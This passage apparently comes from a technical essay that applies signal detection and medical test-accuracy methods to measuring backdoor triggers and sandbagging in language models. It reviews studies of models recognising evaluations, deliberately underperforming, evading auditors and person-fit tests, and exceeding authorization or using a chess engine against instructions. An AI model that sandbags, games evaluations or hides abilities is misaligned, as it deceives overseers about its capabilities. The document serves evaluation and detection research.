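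*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies the same correction to real patients. Of 2,688 people who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease, only 471 then had an angiogram, an invasive X-ray of the arteries that settles the diagnosis. The last three columns below are calculated from the two papers' figures.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Diagnostic odds ratio |
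|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancer scan, biopsied patients only** | 0.91 | 0.42 | 1.55 | −0.56 | 14 |
| **Cancer scan, corrected** | 0.57 | 0.09 | 1.54 | 0.59 | 14 |
| **Heart scan, patients with angiograms only** | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.90 | −1.51 | 6.6 |
| **Heart scan, corrected** | 0.82 | 0.41 | 1.14 | −0.34 | 6.6 |

In both examples the bias distorts the criterion far more than the discrimination. The diagnostic odds ratio doesn't change, because if doctors verify nine times as many positive results as negative ones, they multiply the hits and the false alarms by the same factor, which cancels out in the ratio. Since d′ is closely related to the odds ratio, it changes only a little. A researcher who ignored verification bias could therefore get d′ roughly right and still mistake a cautious test for one that gives positive results too readily.

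The correction has its own problems. If the 40 biopsies of people with normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected hit rate would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers point out that no good method should depend so much on a single patient out of 500. The correction also fails if doctors choose whom to verify on other grounds, such as unrecorded symptoms. For the heart scans, Arifin and Yusof tried a method that allows for this and got a hit rate of 71% and a false alarm rate of 36%, compared with 82% and 41%.

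Researchers have often overlooked the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had it.

With a known trigger phrase, a tester can avoid verification bias by searching all her prompts for the phrase. The bias becomes a risk when recognizing the trigger takes human judgment, as it may for a topic or writing style. Reviewers will naturally read the outputs that show the target behavior and check whether the trigger was present. They will read few of the normal outputs, so they will leave out most of the cases where the model behaved normally, with or without the trigger. Their hit rate and false alarm rate will both be too high, and the model will look more disposed to the behavior than it is.

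Correcting for this would be nearly impossible with a rare trigger. In the example with ten million requests, the model missed only five triggered requests, and its true hit rate is 95%. Suppose reviewers check every flawed output and 10,000 of the normal ones. They will almost certainly find none of the five misses, and the corrected hit rate will be 100%. If they found one, the correction would count it as about 1,000 misses, and the hit rate would drop to 9%. Writing new prompts that contain the trigger would take far less work than reading more logs and give a more accurate estimate.

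### What an accuracy study has to report

Medical journals try to make these problems visible through a reporting guideline called STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy). The 2015 version lists 30 items, which *The STARD reporting checklist* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2025) provides as a form for authors to complete. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts the list to medical tests that use AI, with 18 new or modified items. More than 240 people helped draw up the AI version.

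The guideline requires papers to include the table of test results against true conditions, so that readers can calculate any measure they like, and to give confidence intervals. A backdoor paper that reports only an attack success rate would fail the first requirement.

The STARD-AI checklist includes items on how researchers found their participants and whether these were a consecutive series, a random sample or the people who were easiest to recruit. Other items cover how severe the disease was in participants who had it and which other conditions the rest had. These other conditions matter because researchers should try a pneumonia test on people with bronchitis as well as on healthy volunteers. For AI tests, researchers must also report whether their data resemble the population in which doctors will use the test, and how any outside data differ from the training data.

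Other items limit researchers' freedom to improve their results after the fact. Researchers must state the cutoff for a positive result and whether they chose it in advance. Pavlou and colleagues explain that choosing the cutoff after seeing the data makes a test look more accurate than it is, especially in a small study. Researchers must also say whether the people who interpreted the test knew the true diagnosis, and whether those who made the diagnosis knew the test result.

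The checklist also includes a question about how the researchers handled unclear results. Leaving them out removes the hardest cases. Pavlou and colleagues describe an analysis of CT scans of the heart's arteries in which some images were unreadable. Counting the unreadable images as errors gave an AUC of 0.93, while other methods gave 0.96 to 0.99.

That strict rule doesn't carry over well to language models. In the replication where Qwen's default introduction acted as a trigger, it would count incoherent answers as misses when the introduction was present and as false alarms when it was absent. This would make d′ for misalignment −0.18, which would suggest that the introduction made misaligned answers less likely. That is another reason to count incoherent answers separately.

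STARD lists what researchers should report. A badly designed study can satisfy every item, but the reporting lets readers see its flaws. A checklist for AI evaluations could borrow many of these items.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A medical study needs a reference standard, an independent way of establishing who has the disease. Someone testing a planted backdoor has a better standard than most doctors do, because she put the trigger into the prompts herself. But the model may have learned a different trigger from the one she planted, as happened with the three Latin words that activated the backdoor in almost any order.

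Doctors have the same trouble with imperfect reference standards. Pavlou and colleagues describe an early study of chest scans for COVID-19 that reported a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of only 25%. The reference standard was a single laboratory test that can miss early infections, so some of the people counted as false alarms may have had the disease.

For an emergent trigger, or one planted by an unknown attacker, the tester has no reference standard. She may try to infer the trigger by looking for a feature shared by the prompts that produced the behavior. If she then measures H and F on those same prompts, the results will be too good, because she chose the trigger to fit them. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. It occurred in a study of scans for blocked brain shunts, where the reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate, which they made after seeing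 the scans. The tester can avoid most of this bias by writing new prompts with and without the suspected trigger. Testing on these will show whether it has an effect, but not whether the model has other triggers.

The other important difference is that an attacker can read about a detector and plant a backdoor of the kind it misses. Medicine has some adversaries, such as people who feign illness, but most accuracy studies can treat their patients as a sample from a stable population. Suppose a detector catches every backdoor made with typical training settings and no others, and 90% of the backdoors in a benchmark are typical. Its hit rate is 90% on the benchmark but zero against an attacker who knows its weakness. When attackers can adapt in this way, a detector's benchmark average is much less useful than its worst result on any kind of backdoor that an attacker could plausibly make.

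The attacker also decides how often the trigger appears. A hospital can estimate next winter's pneumonia cases from last winter's, but a trigger might be absent from a model's traffic for a year and then appear in a thousand requests in an hour. A predictive value calculated from past logs would be useless then. It might also help the attacker, because a team that has traced 30,000 earlier flaws to ordinary mistakes will be slow to suspect the next one.

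Emergent triggers are more like diseases in this respect. In Dubiński and colleagues' models, nobody designed the link between code formatting and misaligned answers to get past a test, so a representative sample of real prompts would give a fair estimate of how often that link causes harm.

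## Sandbagging as recognizing a test and underperforming on it

When a model sandbags, the trigger is the evaluation, and the target behavior is failing at something the model can do. Both are harder to observe than a trigger like a Latin phrase and a behavior like switching to French. A tester can't identify an evaluation by searching the prompt for a fixed phrase, and a wrong answer looks the same whether the model is sandbagging or can't do the task.

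### Three stages behind one score

Sandbagging lowers a score in three stages. The model recognizes that it is being evaluated, it holds back instead of trying, and it then fails questions that it could have answered. Write A for the model's accuracy when it tries, r for the share of test questions that it recognizes as a test, w for the share of those on which it holds back, and s for its accuracy when it holds back. Then

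score = A − r × w × (A − s)

Very different models can end up with the same score:

| | A | r | w | s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can't do the task** | 50% | any | 0% | | 50% |
| **Often misses that it is a test** | 80% | 60% | 100% | 30% | 50% |
| **Often tries anyway** | 80% | 100% | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| **Always holds back, but only a little** | 80% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy alone can't distinguish these four models, and they call for different responses. More realistic test questions would raise the second model's score, because it would recognize fewer of them as tests, but they wouldn't raise the first model's. The developer of the third would want to know what makes it underperform on some questions and not others.

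Genuine mistakes also distort d′ if the tester counts every wrong answer as the target behavior. Tarun, one of the password-locked models that Taylor and colleagues built, solved 41% of a set of coding problems normally and 54% when the prompt contained its password. Treating the missing password as the trigger gives a hit rate of 59%, a false alarm rate of 46% and a d′ of only 0.33. Nearly half of the problems were too hard for Tarun even with the password. If the password never caused a failure, Tarun failed without it on about a quarter of the problems it could solve. The same rate of underperformance would produce a larger d′ on an easier benchmark.

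### Recognizing an evaluation

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured the first stage, recognizing a test, by itself. They collected 746 language model transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment (ordinary use), and had 12 models judge which kind each was. Each judge read a transcript and answered up to five either-or questions, such as whether the exchange came from a benchmark or a production setting. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to pick each judge's questions separately from a list of 20, because a question that works well for one model can be nearly useless for another.

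AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 to 1.7. The last column below is calculated from those figures, assuming normal distributions with equal variance and a model that underperforms whenever it believes it is being evaluated.

| Judge | AUROC | d′ | Ordinary tasks on which it would hold back, if it held back on 90% of evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0.76 | 1.00 | 61% |
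| **GPT-5.4** | 0.83 | 1.35 | 47% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.87 | 1.59 | 38% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0.89 | 1.73 | 33% |

Even a sandbagger that could tell evaluations from real use as well as the best judge would fail its users on a third of their tasks if it held back on nearly every evaluation, and somebody would notice. If it kept those failures to 1% of users' tasks, it would hold back on only about 28% of evaluations.

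That is only slightly reassuring, because the figures are averages over many kinds of transcript, and a model hiding a dangerous ability would only need to recognize the tests for that ability. Some benchmarks are very easy to recognize. On a subset of them, three of the newest judges gave an average score above 0.83. Newer models also did better than older ones from the same company, so models released since then can probably tell the difference more reliably.

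Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, since a model that can't spot an evaluation when asked is unlikely to spot one unasked. Asking could also make a judge suspicious of every transcript, so they report AUROC, which doesn't depend on the judge's threshold for calling a transcript an evaluation. This protects the result unless the question makes judges more suspicious of some transcripts than of others.

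There are also reasons to think the limit is too low. A judge could hide its awareness of evaluations by answering dishonestly, and nobody has tested for that. Because the score comes from five either-or answers, it has only six possible values, so many pairs of transcripts tie. A finer scale might separate some of them. The study measures whether models can recognize evaluations, not whether they think about it during a task or act on it.

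The wording of a question can reverse a model's answer about whether a transcript is an evaluation. GPT-5.4 was given transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work. When asked about the likely motivation behind the task, it labeled 0% to 5% of them as evaluations. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it labeled more than 89% as evaluations. It apparently treated them as practical tasks within a test, and both answers are reasonable. A hit rate for "recognizing evaluations" is therefore hard to interpret without the question.

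### Who wrote the deployment transcripts

The choice of control set also matters. Developers can rarely collect deployment transcripts from a model they haven't released, so they use conversations with other models. To test whether this affects the measurement, Li and colleagues had six models judge deployment transcripts from all six, with about 50 for each pairing. Since every transcript came from ordinary use, an ideal judge would have scored them all at zero.

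Transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.41, and those from the other models about 0.57. Every judge found the Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts the most natural, including judges from other companies, so models recognizing their own style doesn't explain the result. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. This creates a form of spectrum bias, in which a judge tested against mostly Claude transcripts would look better at recognizing evaluations than the same judge tested against mostly Gemini ones, and the ranking of judges could also change.

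A plausible fix is to delete the last message from a real conversation and have the model under test write a new one. The researchers tried this with up to nine messages, and the original author still explained 8% to 11% of the variation. They recommend using deployment transcripts from the judge's own model family where possible, and offer a statistical correction for mixed collections. The correction moves AUROC closer to the same-family result, but its size depends on a weight they chose cautiously because some groups of transcripts were small.

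### Good discrimination with a strong lean

A model that judges whether transcripts come from evaluations can rank them well by likelihood and still label far too many as evaluations. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *ShutdownMod*. Their main experiment inserts a shutdown request into a recorded session of an AI agent at work and checks whether the agent stops. They worried that agents would recognize this as a test, so they had two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation.

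They first calibrated these judges on a separate collection of labeled transcripts. On average, the judges gave evaluations a 96.6% chance of being a test and real deployment transcripts an 80.7% chance. Despite the high scores for real transcripts, the judges discriminated well between the two, with an AUROC of 0.942 and a d′ of about 2.2.

The researchers corrected for this bias toward high scores by setting the cutoff at 0.95, which correctly classified 90.0% of the evaluations and 91.8% of the deployment transcripts. At that cutoff, c is 0.06, which is almost neutral. A more natural cutoff of 0.5 would have raised the false alarm rate to at least 67%, with no change in how well the scores separated the two groups. The deployment transcripts averaged 0.807, and because 91.8% of them scored below 0.95, the average could only be that high if at least two thirds scored above 0.5.

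The 90.0% and 91.8% give a d′ of 2.67, higher than the 2.2 from AUROC. Choosing the cutoff on the same transcripts inflates the 2.67 a little, and scores crowded near the top of a scale are unlikely to follow the two normal curves of equal width that d′ assumes.

The calibration may not carry over to other transcripts. The main experiment included recorded sessions in which real developers worked with a coding agent. Before the shutdown request appeared, these sessions scored 0.430 on average, about half the 0.807 for deployment transcripts in the calibration set, though both came from real use. Adding the request and the agent's reply raised the average to 0.788. Biyani and colleagues point out that this is close to the score for real deployment, so the test blends in. It does blend in with the calibration set, but the request made the sessions look much more like tests than they had a moment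 earlier.

These scores come from outside judges who read the transcript afterwards, so they don't measure what the acting agent believed. But if an agent shared the judges' bias toward calling interactions evaluations and had a policy of underperforming in evaluations, it would underperform for most of its users. A sandbagging model would therefore need a well-placed criterion for deciding that it is being tested, as well as good discrimination between tests and real use.

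### Scoring below chance

Psychologists have long studied the second stage, holding back. People sometimes fake memory loss to win a lawsuit or a disability payment, so a psychologist who sees a low score has to decide whether the person is underperforming on purpose. Psychologists developed tests for this, which they called symptom validity tests or effort tests. Bigler, in a paper commissioned for the US National Academies, says the newer term is "performance validity test".

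Some of these tests use a forced choice. The Victoria Symptom Validity Test, for example, shows a person a number and later asks which of two numbers it was. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half of the answers right by guessing, so a score far below half is evidence that the person remembers some of the correct answers and is avoiding them.

How low is low enough follows from the binomial distribution. The test has 24 hard items. If someone guesses on all of them, the probability of getting exactly k right is

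P(k) = C(24, k) / 2²⁴

where C(24, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 24. Adding up the values from k = 0 to k = 7 gives 536,155 / 16,777,216, or 3.2%. Only about one guesser in 31 would get seven or fewer right. Someone who recognized ten of the numbers, deliberately chose wrongly on those and guessed on the other 14 would get seven right on average.

As in any forced-choice test, a reluctance to say yes can't explain the result. In signal detection terms, a score of 7 out of 24 corresponds to a d′ of −0.78, which means the person's answers carry information about the truth but tend to be wrong.

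Scores this low are strong evidence of faking, but most people who fake don't produce them. In *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice*, Svete, Tindell and colleagues (2025) call below-chance scores the best determinant of malingering, which means deliberately faking or exaggerating symptoms for gain. They examined records of 1,300 people, mostly with claims for head injuries or workers' compensation, and classified 317 as malingering because they had failed at least three validity scales. The table shows the results for the Victoria test's hard items and for a second test with a much higher cutoff.

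| Failing score | Malingering group | Everyone else | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Victoria test, hard items: 7 or fewer of 24** | 32.1% | 1.3% | 1.76 | 1.35 |
| **Test of Memory Malingering, second trial: 45 or fewer of 50** | 71.9% | 6.7% | 2.08 | 0.46 |

The d′ values are too high, because failing either test helped to put a person in the malingering group. The difference in criterion is more informative. The below-chance rule is very strict and misses two thirds of the group. The second test catches far more people. It looks hard but is so easy that even people with real memory problems usually do well, so a score of 45 out of 50 is already suspicious. Setting that cutoff requires knowing how genuine patients score, while the below-chance rule needs only arithmetic. According to Svete and colleagues, research in this field has aimed to keep false positives to 10% or less, because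 wrongly accusing someone of faking can do great harm.

A score below chance is weaker evidence of sandbagging when each question has more answer options. On 24 questions with ten options each, a guesser would get none right 8% of the time, so even a score of zero would be weak evidence. Asking more questions fixes that, but not the difficulty of telling how much the model knows. With two options, a model that can rule out the wrong one knows the right one, but with ten, it might recognize one absurd option per question and know nothing else. If it tried its best, it would guess among the other nine and score about 11%. If it always chose the absurd option, it would score zero. Over enough questions, that zero would be real evidence of holding back, but the hidden ability would only have raised the model's score about one percentage point above chance.

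### Models told to underperform

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether sandbagging by language models can be detected this way. Three small models answered 2,000 ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. One set of instructions told them that they were being evaluated and should deliberately underperform. Because the models didn't have to recognize the test themselves, the experiment was mainly about how a model underperforms.

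The preregistered plan was to continue the research if at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below 10%. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%. The table averages the results over the four subjects.

| | Answering honestly | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen-2.5-7B** | 45% | 43% | 6% |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 40% | 26% | 21% |
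| **Phi-3.5-mini** | 42% | 39% | 5% |

When told to "deliberately underperform", Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. They could have scored far below chance. When told to pick the least likely answer (last column), both scored between 2% and 6% in every subject except law, where they stayed near 10%. As with the absurd option, this doesn't require knowing the right answer, but it shows that they could choose wrong answers on purpose.

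Llama complied by shifting its choices toward the middle of the list, with 31.8% on option E and 26.1% on option F, rather than by avoiding correct answers. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when it was supposed to underperform.

That study kept the answers in a fixed order, so the options at E and F might have been unusually tempting. Cacioli (2026) therefore repeated the experiment in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, rotating each question's options by a random number of places. Again only Llama complied. In the original order, its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, and it chose E 51.2% of the time. After the rotation put different content at every position, it chose E 49.9% of the time. It then answered 72.1% of questions correctly when the correct answer was at E and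 4.3% when it was at A.

These figures amount to a change of criterion for each letter. About a tenth of the correct answers were at E after the rotation, which means Llama chose E on 72% of the questions where E was right and about 47% of those where it was wrong. This gives a d′ of 0.65. A model avoiding correct answers would have chosen E less often when it was right than when it was wrong, and d′ would be negative. Llama's answers still reflected some of its knowledge, combined with a strong preference for the middle of the list.

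The test that Cacioli had registered as decisive gave an ambiguous result. It required Llama to choose the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions, and Llama did so on 37.3%. That threshold was too demanding, because a model that ignored the questions and drew letters at random with Llama's frequencies would have repeated a letter only about 31% of the time. Llama also chose the same option in its new position on 19.7% of the questions, compared with about 8% for random draws, which is evidence against the idea that content hardly mattered.

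A sudden preference for certain answer positions could be an easy warning sign to check for, since a tester doesn't need to know the model's true ability to see it. But only one model showed it, under one blunt instruction, and nobody knows how often honest models develop such a preference under pressure. All three models are small and old by current standards. A more capable model could underperform without showing this preference by choosing plausible wrong answers in every position.

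### An auditing game

Auditors have hits and false alarms separate from the model's. Taylor and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, measured these in a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models, including two password-locked sandbaggers. The blue team had to estimate how likely each model was to be sandbagging, without knowing how many were.

A trial game used simple models, but the red team made detection much harder in the final game. It trained a sandbagger called Cedar to copy the answers of a real, weaker model so that its mistakes would look natural. A second sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on security challenges with software tools, and only when the tool description had the usual four-space indentation. Two of the three benign models had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

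In phase one the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. In phase two it could also train the models. The last column below is calculated from the probabilities the blue team gave for each model, treated as confidence ratings.

| | Sandbaggers flagged | Benign models flagged | Classified correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trial game** | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | |
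| **Final game, phase one** | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.33 |
| **Final game, phase two** | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.58 |

The hit rate was 50% every time, so it does not distinguish the three performances. In phase one, the blue team caught Oak, but it judged only Cedar fit to deploy and gave all three benign models a probability of sandbagging above 90%. In phase two, it caught Cedar and cleared one benign model, but became less confident that Oak was sandbagging. The AUC suggests that access to training improved the team's ranking of the models from worse than chance to slightly better than chance. However, the probabilities are rough because the rules rewarded extreme ones, and each AUC is based on only six pairs of models.

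The blue team raised a false alarm about Yew, a benign copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra layers that only made it look larger. The team had the original model for comparison and knew the original was harmless, but still gave Yew a 95% chance of sandbagging, partly because Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed. Since the two models behave alike, greater skill at reading transcripts could not have helped the team tell them apart. The auditors expected more from a larger model, which lowered their criterion for judging that Yew was sandbagging.

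Training a model on one correct demonstration of a task was the best method for recovering hidden ability. It restored Cedar's performance across the benchmarks. In a later analysis, it raised Oak's score on the security challenges by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training had evidently taught Oak something new as well as unlocking what it already knew. Benign models can also learn from a demonstration, and one gained 10 points on a science test. This training is therefore a good way to remove sandbagging, but improvement after it is not reliable evidence that a model was sandbagging.

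Activation probes, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception inside the model, gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. But they also reacted to double negatives in a benign model, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates, and the confidence intervals support this. When auditors catch one sandbagger out of two, the 95% confidence interval for their hit rate runs from 1% to 99%. When they raise three false alarms out of three, the interval for their false-alarm rate runs from 29% to 100%. Even a perfect result in one game would have been weak evidence of skill, because an auditor who flagged two of the five models at random would have a one-in-ten chance of getting everything right. The results of the two phases can't be added together because both phases used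 the same five models. The red team also designed those models to defeat the auditors, so they don't represent sandbagging models in general.

A small game can show that an outcome is possible without establishing how often it happens. One model is enough to show that a sandbagger can go undetected through 160 hours of people reading its transcripts and varying its prompts. Yew shows that auditors can also mistake a model that isn't sandbagging for one that is.

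### Improbable patterns of answers

A larger study looked for sandbagging in the pattern of a model's answers. It uses item response theory, which school examiners developed to compare students who have taken different tests. The theory gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and each test-taker an ability θ. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is another psychometric function, with the question's difficulty as its threshold and its discrimination as its slope.

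Once an examiner knows these numbers, she can check whether a person's answers fit together. Suppose that at someone's estimated ability she should have a 90% chance on each of five easy questions and a 10% chance on each of five hard ones. The expected score is five. She could reach it by getting all the easy questions right, or by failing two easy ones and passing two hard ones, which would be peculiar. A person-fit statistic called l_z measures how peculiar:

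l_z = (log-likelihood of the answers − its expected value) / its standard deviation

All three of these patterns score 5 out of 10:

| Easy questions right | Hard questions right | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 0 | 1.05 |
| **4** | 1 | −1.05 |
| **3** | 2 | −3.16 |

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this to language models. They fitted the theory to eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models. For one benchmark, HarmBench, which contains harmful requests, they then told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. "Sandbagging" here means refusing more than usual to look safe, which gives the model a better score than it deserves. The statistics work the same way whether a model's score is too high or too low.

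The instruction covered every question in some runs, and in others only the type of harm where the model was weakest or only questions with a trigger phrase. The researchers flagged a run if its l_z fell below the 10th percentile of 171 ordinary models, which sets the false alarm rate at 10%.

| Extra caution applied to | Runs flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's weakest type of harm** | 90% | 2.56 |
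| **Questions with a trigger phrase** | 97% | 3.16 |
| **Every question** | 35% | 0.90 |

Person-fit detected 80% to 100% of the selective runs, depending on the wording of the instruction. When the model was cautious throughout, the detection rate averaged only 35%. It was 18% to 20% for two of the three wordings, barely above the rate for honest models, and 70% for the third, which gave the model an incentive to be cautious.

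The weakness is inherent in the method. A model that holds back by the same amount on every question answers like an ordinary model of lower ability, and the statistic compares its answers with those of such a model. Selective sandbagging makes one group of answers inconsistent with another, so a sandbagger that discriminates sharply between its target questions and the rest is easier to catch this way than one that underperforms on everything.

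Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest a second test for the uniform case. The auditor estimates the model's ability again from 40 questions and compares the result with an earlier estimate. This caught 84% of the uniform runs, and the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of each kind of run. Flagging every model that fails either test can only raise the false-alarm rate, which is already 10% with the first test, person-fit. At that rate, an auditor would have to re-examine about 17 of the 171 ordinary models.

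All the sandbagging in the study came from instructions in the prompt, and the researchers expect that models trained to sandbag may be harder to catch. Cedar would be difficult to catch because it learned to copy a real, weaker model. It probably finds the same questions easy and hard as that model does, so its l_z would look normal. The second test would expose the drop in ability only if someone had measured Cedar before it learned to sandbag.

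## Estimating and reporting the two quantities

A tester measures a backdoor or a sandbagger from counts, some of which may be very small. A precise backdoor may produce no false alarms in a test of ordinary length. Since z(0) is minus infinity, the estimated d′ is then infinite. This estimate is hard to believe, because a longer test would probably have caught a false alarm.

### When there are no false alarms

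Psychologists have two usual ways to replace a zero. The 1/(2N) rule, which is the half-case correction applied earlier to the model that always answers in German, changes zero false alarms in N trials to half of one and leaves other counts alone. The log-linear rule adds half a case to every cell of the two-by-two table, whether or not any cell is empty:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (triggered inputs + 1)

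F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (untriggered inputs + 1)

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared the rules by simulating 10,000 experiments for each of many conditions. With a true d′ of 3, a false alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the log-linear estimates averaged 2.98 and the 1/(2N) estimates averaged 3.12. The log-linear average was always a little too low and approached the true value as trials increased, while the 1/(2N) average could be too high or too low. Hautus therefore prefers the log-linear rule. The tester also doesn't have to switch formulas under this rule when the first false alarm appears.

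Both rules do worse when the criterion is far from neutral, as it is in many backdoors. In one simulation, an observer with a true d′ of 1 said yes to nearly everything, and the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56 from 100 trials. The error in d′ is exactly the same when yes and no are exchanged, which corresponds to a model that shows the target behavior on 5% of triggered inputs and 0.4% of others.

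Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, call such corrections arbitrary. This matters when, for example, a model shows the target behavior on 72 of 100 triggered inputs and on none of the untriggered ones. The table applies the log-linear rule to this example with control sets of three sizes.

| Untriggered inputs, no false alarms | d′ | c | 95% upper limit for F | d′ at that limit |
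|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 3.16 | 1.00 | 3% | 2.46 |
| **1,000** | 3.87 | 1.36 | 0.3% | 3.33 |
| **10,000** | 4.47 | 1.66 | 0.03% | 4.01 |

All three rows could describe the same model. A tester who runs more controls will report stronger trigger discrimination and a weaker disposition, even though she has learned only that false alarms are rarer than she could previously tell.

The last two columns come from the rule of three. If the true false alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. After n trials without a false alarm, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. With 10,000 controls, "d′ is at least about 4.0" is a better summary than "d′ is 4.47", although this bound treats the hit rate as exact.

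Developers sometimes publish results with zero observed failures. In announcing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its authorization. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. If the 0% came from 50 runs, the true rate could still be about 6%, and if it came from 1,000 runs, about 0.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

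Even a very small sample can establish that something changed. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), Astra's task was to play chess in a test of "your ability", with a chess engine available on the computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 games. Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, and Astra used the engine in none of five games. With only five games, the true rate of engine use with the definition could be as high as 45%. But if the definition had made no difference, the chance that the five games in which Astra didn't use the engine would be exactly the five with the definition is 1 in 53,130.

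### Many samples from few prompts

Hoang's 25 games all came from two versions of one prompt, so they are good evidence about those two versions but weak evidence about how Astra treats other requests to rely on its own ability.

The same problem affects any test that samples each prompt repeatedly. Suppose the tester of the Ada Quill model collects 1,000 untriggered answers by running ten prompts 100 times each. If one prompt happens to encourage German, it will do so again and again, so 100 answers to it are worth much less than answers to 100 different prompts. Survey statisticians handle this with an effective sample size:

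effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. With a ρ of 0.3, the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 33 independent ones. Running each prompt a million times would not raise the equivalent above 34.

If none of the 1,000 answers is in German, the rule of three gives the tester an upper limit of 0.3% when she treats the answers as independent and about 9% when she uses the effective sample size. She can't estimate ρ from answers that are all alike, so to be safe she could count the ten prompts as ten trials. Up to 26% of similar prompts might then set off the behavior.

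A thousand prompts sampled once each would be far more informative for the same amount of compute. A few repeats per prompt are still useful for distinguishing variation between prompts from variation due to random sampling.

### Estimating both quantities with a regression

A regression can account for repeated prompts and estimate both quantities at once. The tester runs every prompt with and without the trigger, several times each, and fits

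P(target behavior) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x + u + vx)

where x is +½ when the trigger is present and −½ when it is absent. Each prompt has its own u and v. The value of u is how much readier the model is to show the behavior on that prompt than on a typical one, and v is how much more the trigger matters there, which statisticians call the interaction between trigger and prompt. The model treats both as random draws from normal distributions centered on zero.

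For a typical prompt, u and v are zero, so

z(H) = b₀ + b₁/2

z(F) = b₀ − b₁/2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives b₁ = d′, which is trigger discrimination, and averaging the two lines gives b₀ = −c, which is disposition strength. Standard software reports a confidence interval for each coefficient. The model is a mixed probit regression. Replacing Φ with the logistic function makes it a mixed logistic regression, whose b₁ is the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio used in medicine and is usually about 1.7 times as large as d′.

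The regression gives estimates for a typical prompt, while the usual formulas give estimates for the pooled data, and the two can differ considerably. If u has a standard deviation of 1 and v is always zero, a d′ of 3.0 for a typical prompt becomes 2.12 in the pooled data because differences between prompts act as extra noise. The pooled value is more relevant to an operator who receives a similar mixture of requests, but the value for a typical prompt is better for studying what the model has learned.

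Regression doesn't solve the problem of zero false alarms. If the trigger separates the answers perfectly, the best-fitting b₁ is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had this problem with questions that happened to divide their language models perfectly into those that passed and those that failed, so they added priors, which are assumptions that make extreme values unlikely. To test the priors, they fitted the theory to half of the models, chose the 25 AdvBench questions (from a set of harmful requests) with the steepest slopes, and fitted it again to the other half. Those questions kept 68% of their original slope with priors, compared with 28% without them.

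A prior would stabilize a backdoor estimate in the same way. But when there are no false alarms, the prior partly determines d′, just as the half case does in the simpler corrections, so the tester should report the prior.

### An evaluation worked through

Suppose a developer tests a new version of the Ada Quill model on 500 prompts that mention Ada Quill. The developer also uses two control sets, one of 5,000 ordinary user prompts and one of 1,000 near-trigger prompts about people such as Ada Lovelace or an invented Edda Quill. Every prompt in all three sets runs once. The model answers in German on 460 of the triggered prompts, 10 of the ordinary ones and 120 of the near-trigger ones.

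| Control set | H | F | d′ (95% interval) | c (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary prompts** | 0.92 | 0.002 | 4.28 (4.03 to 4.54) | 0.74 (0.61 to 0.86) |
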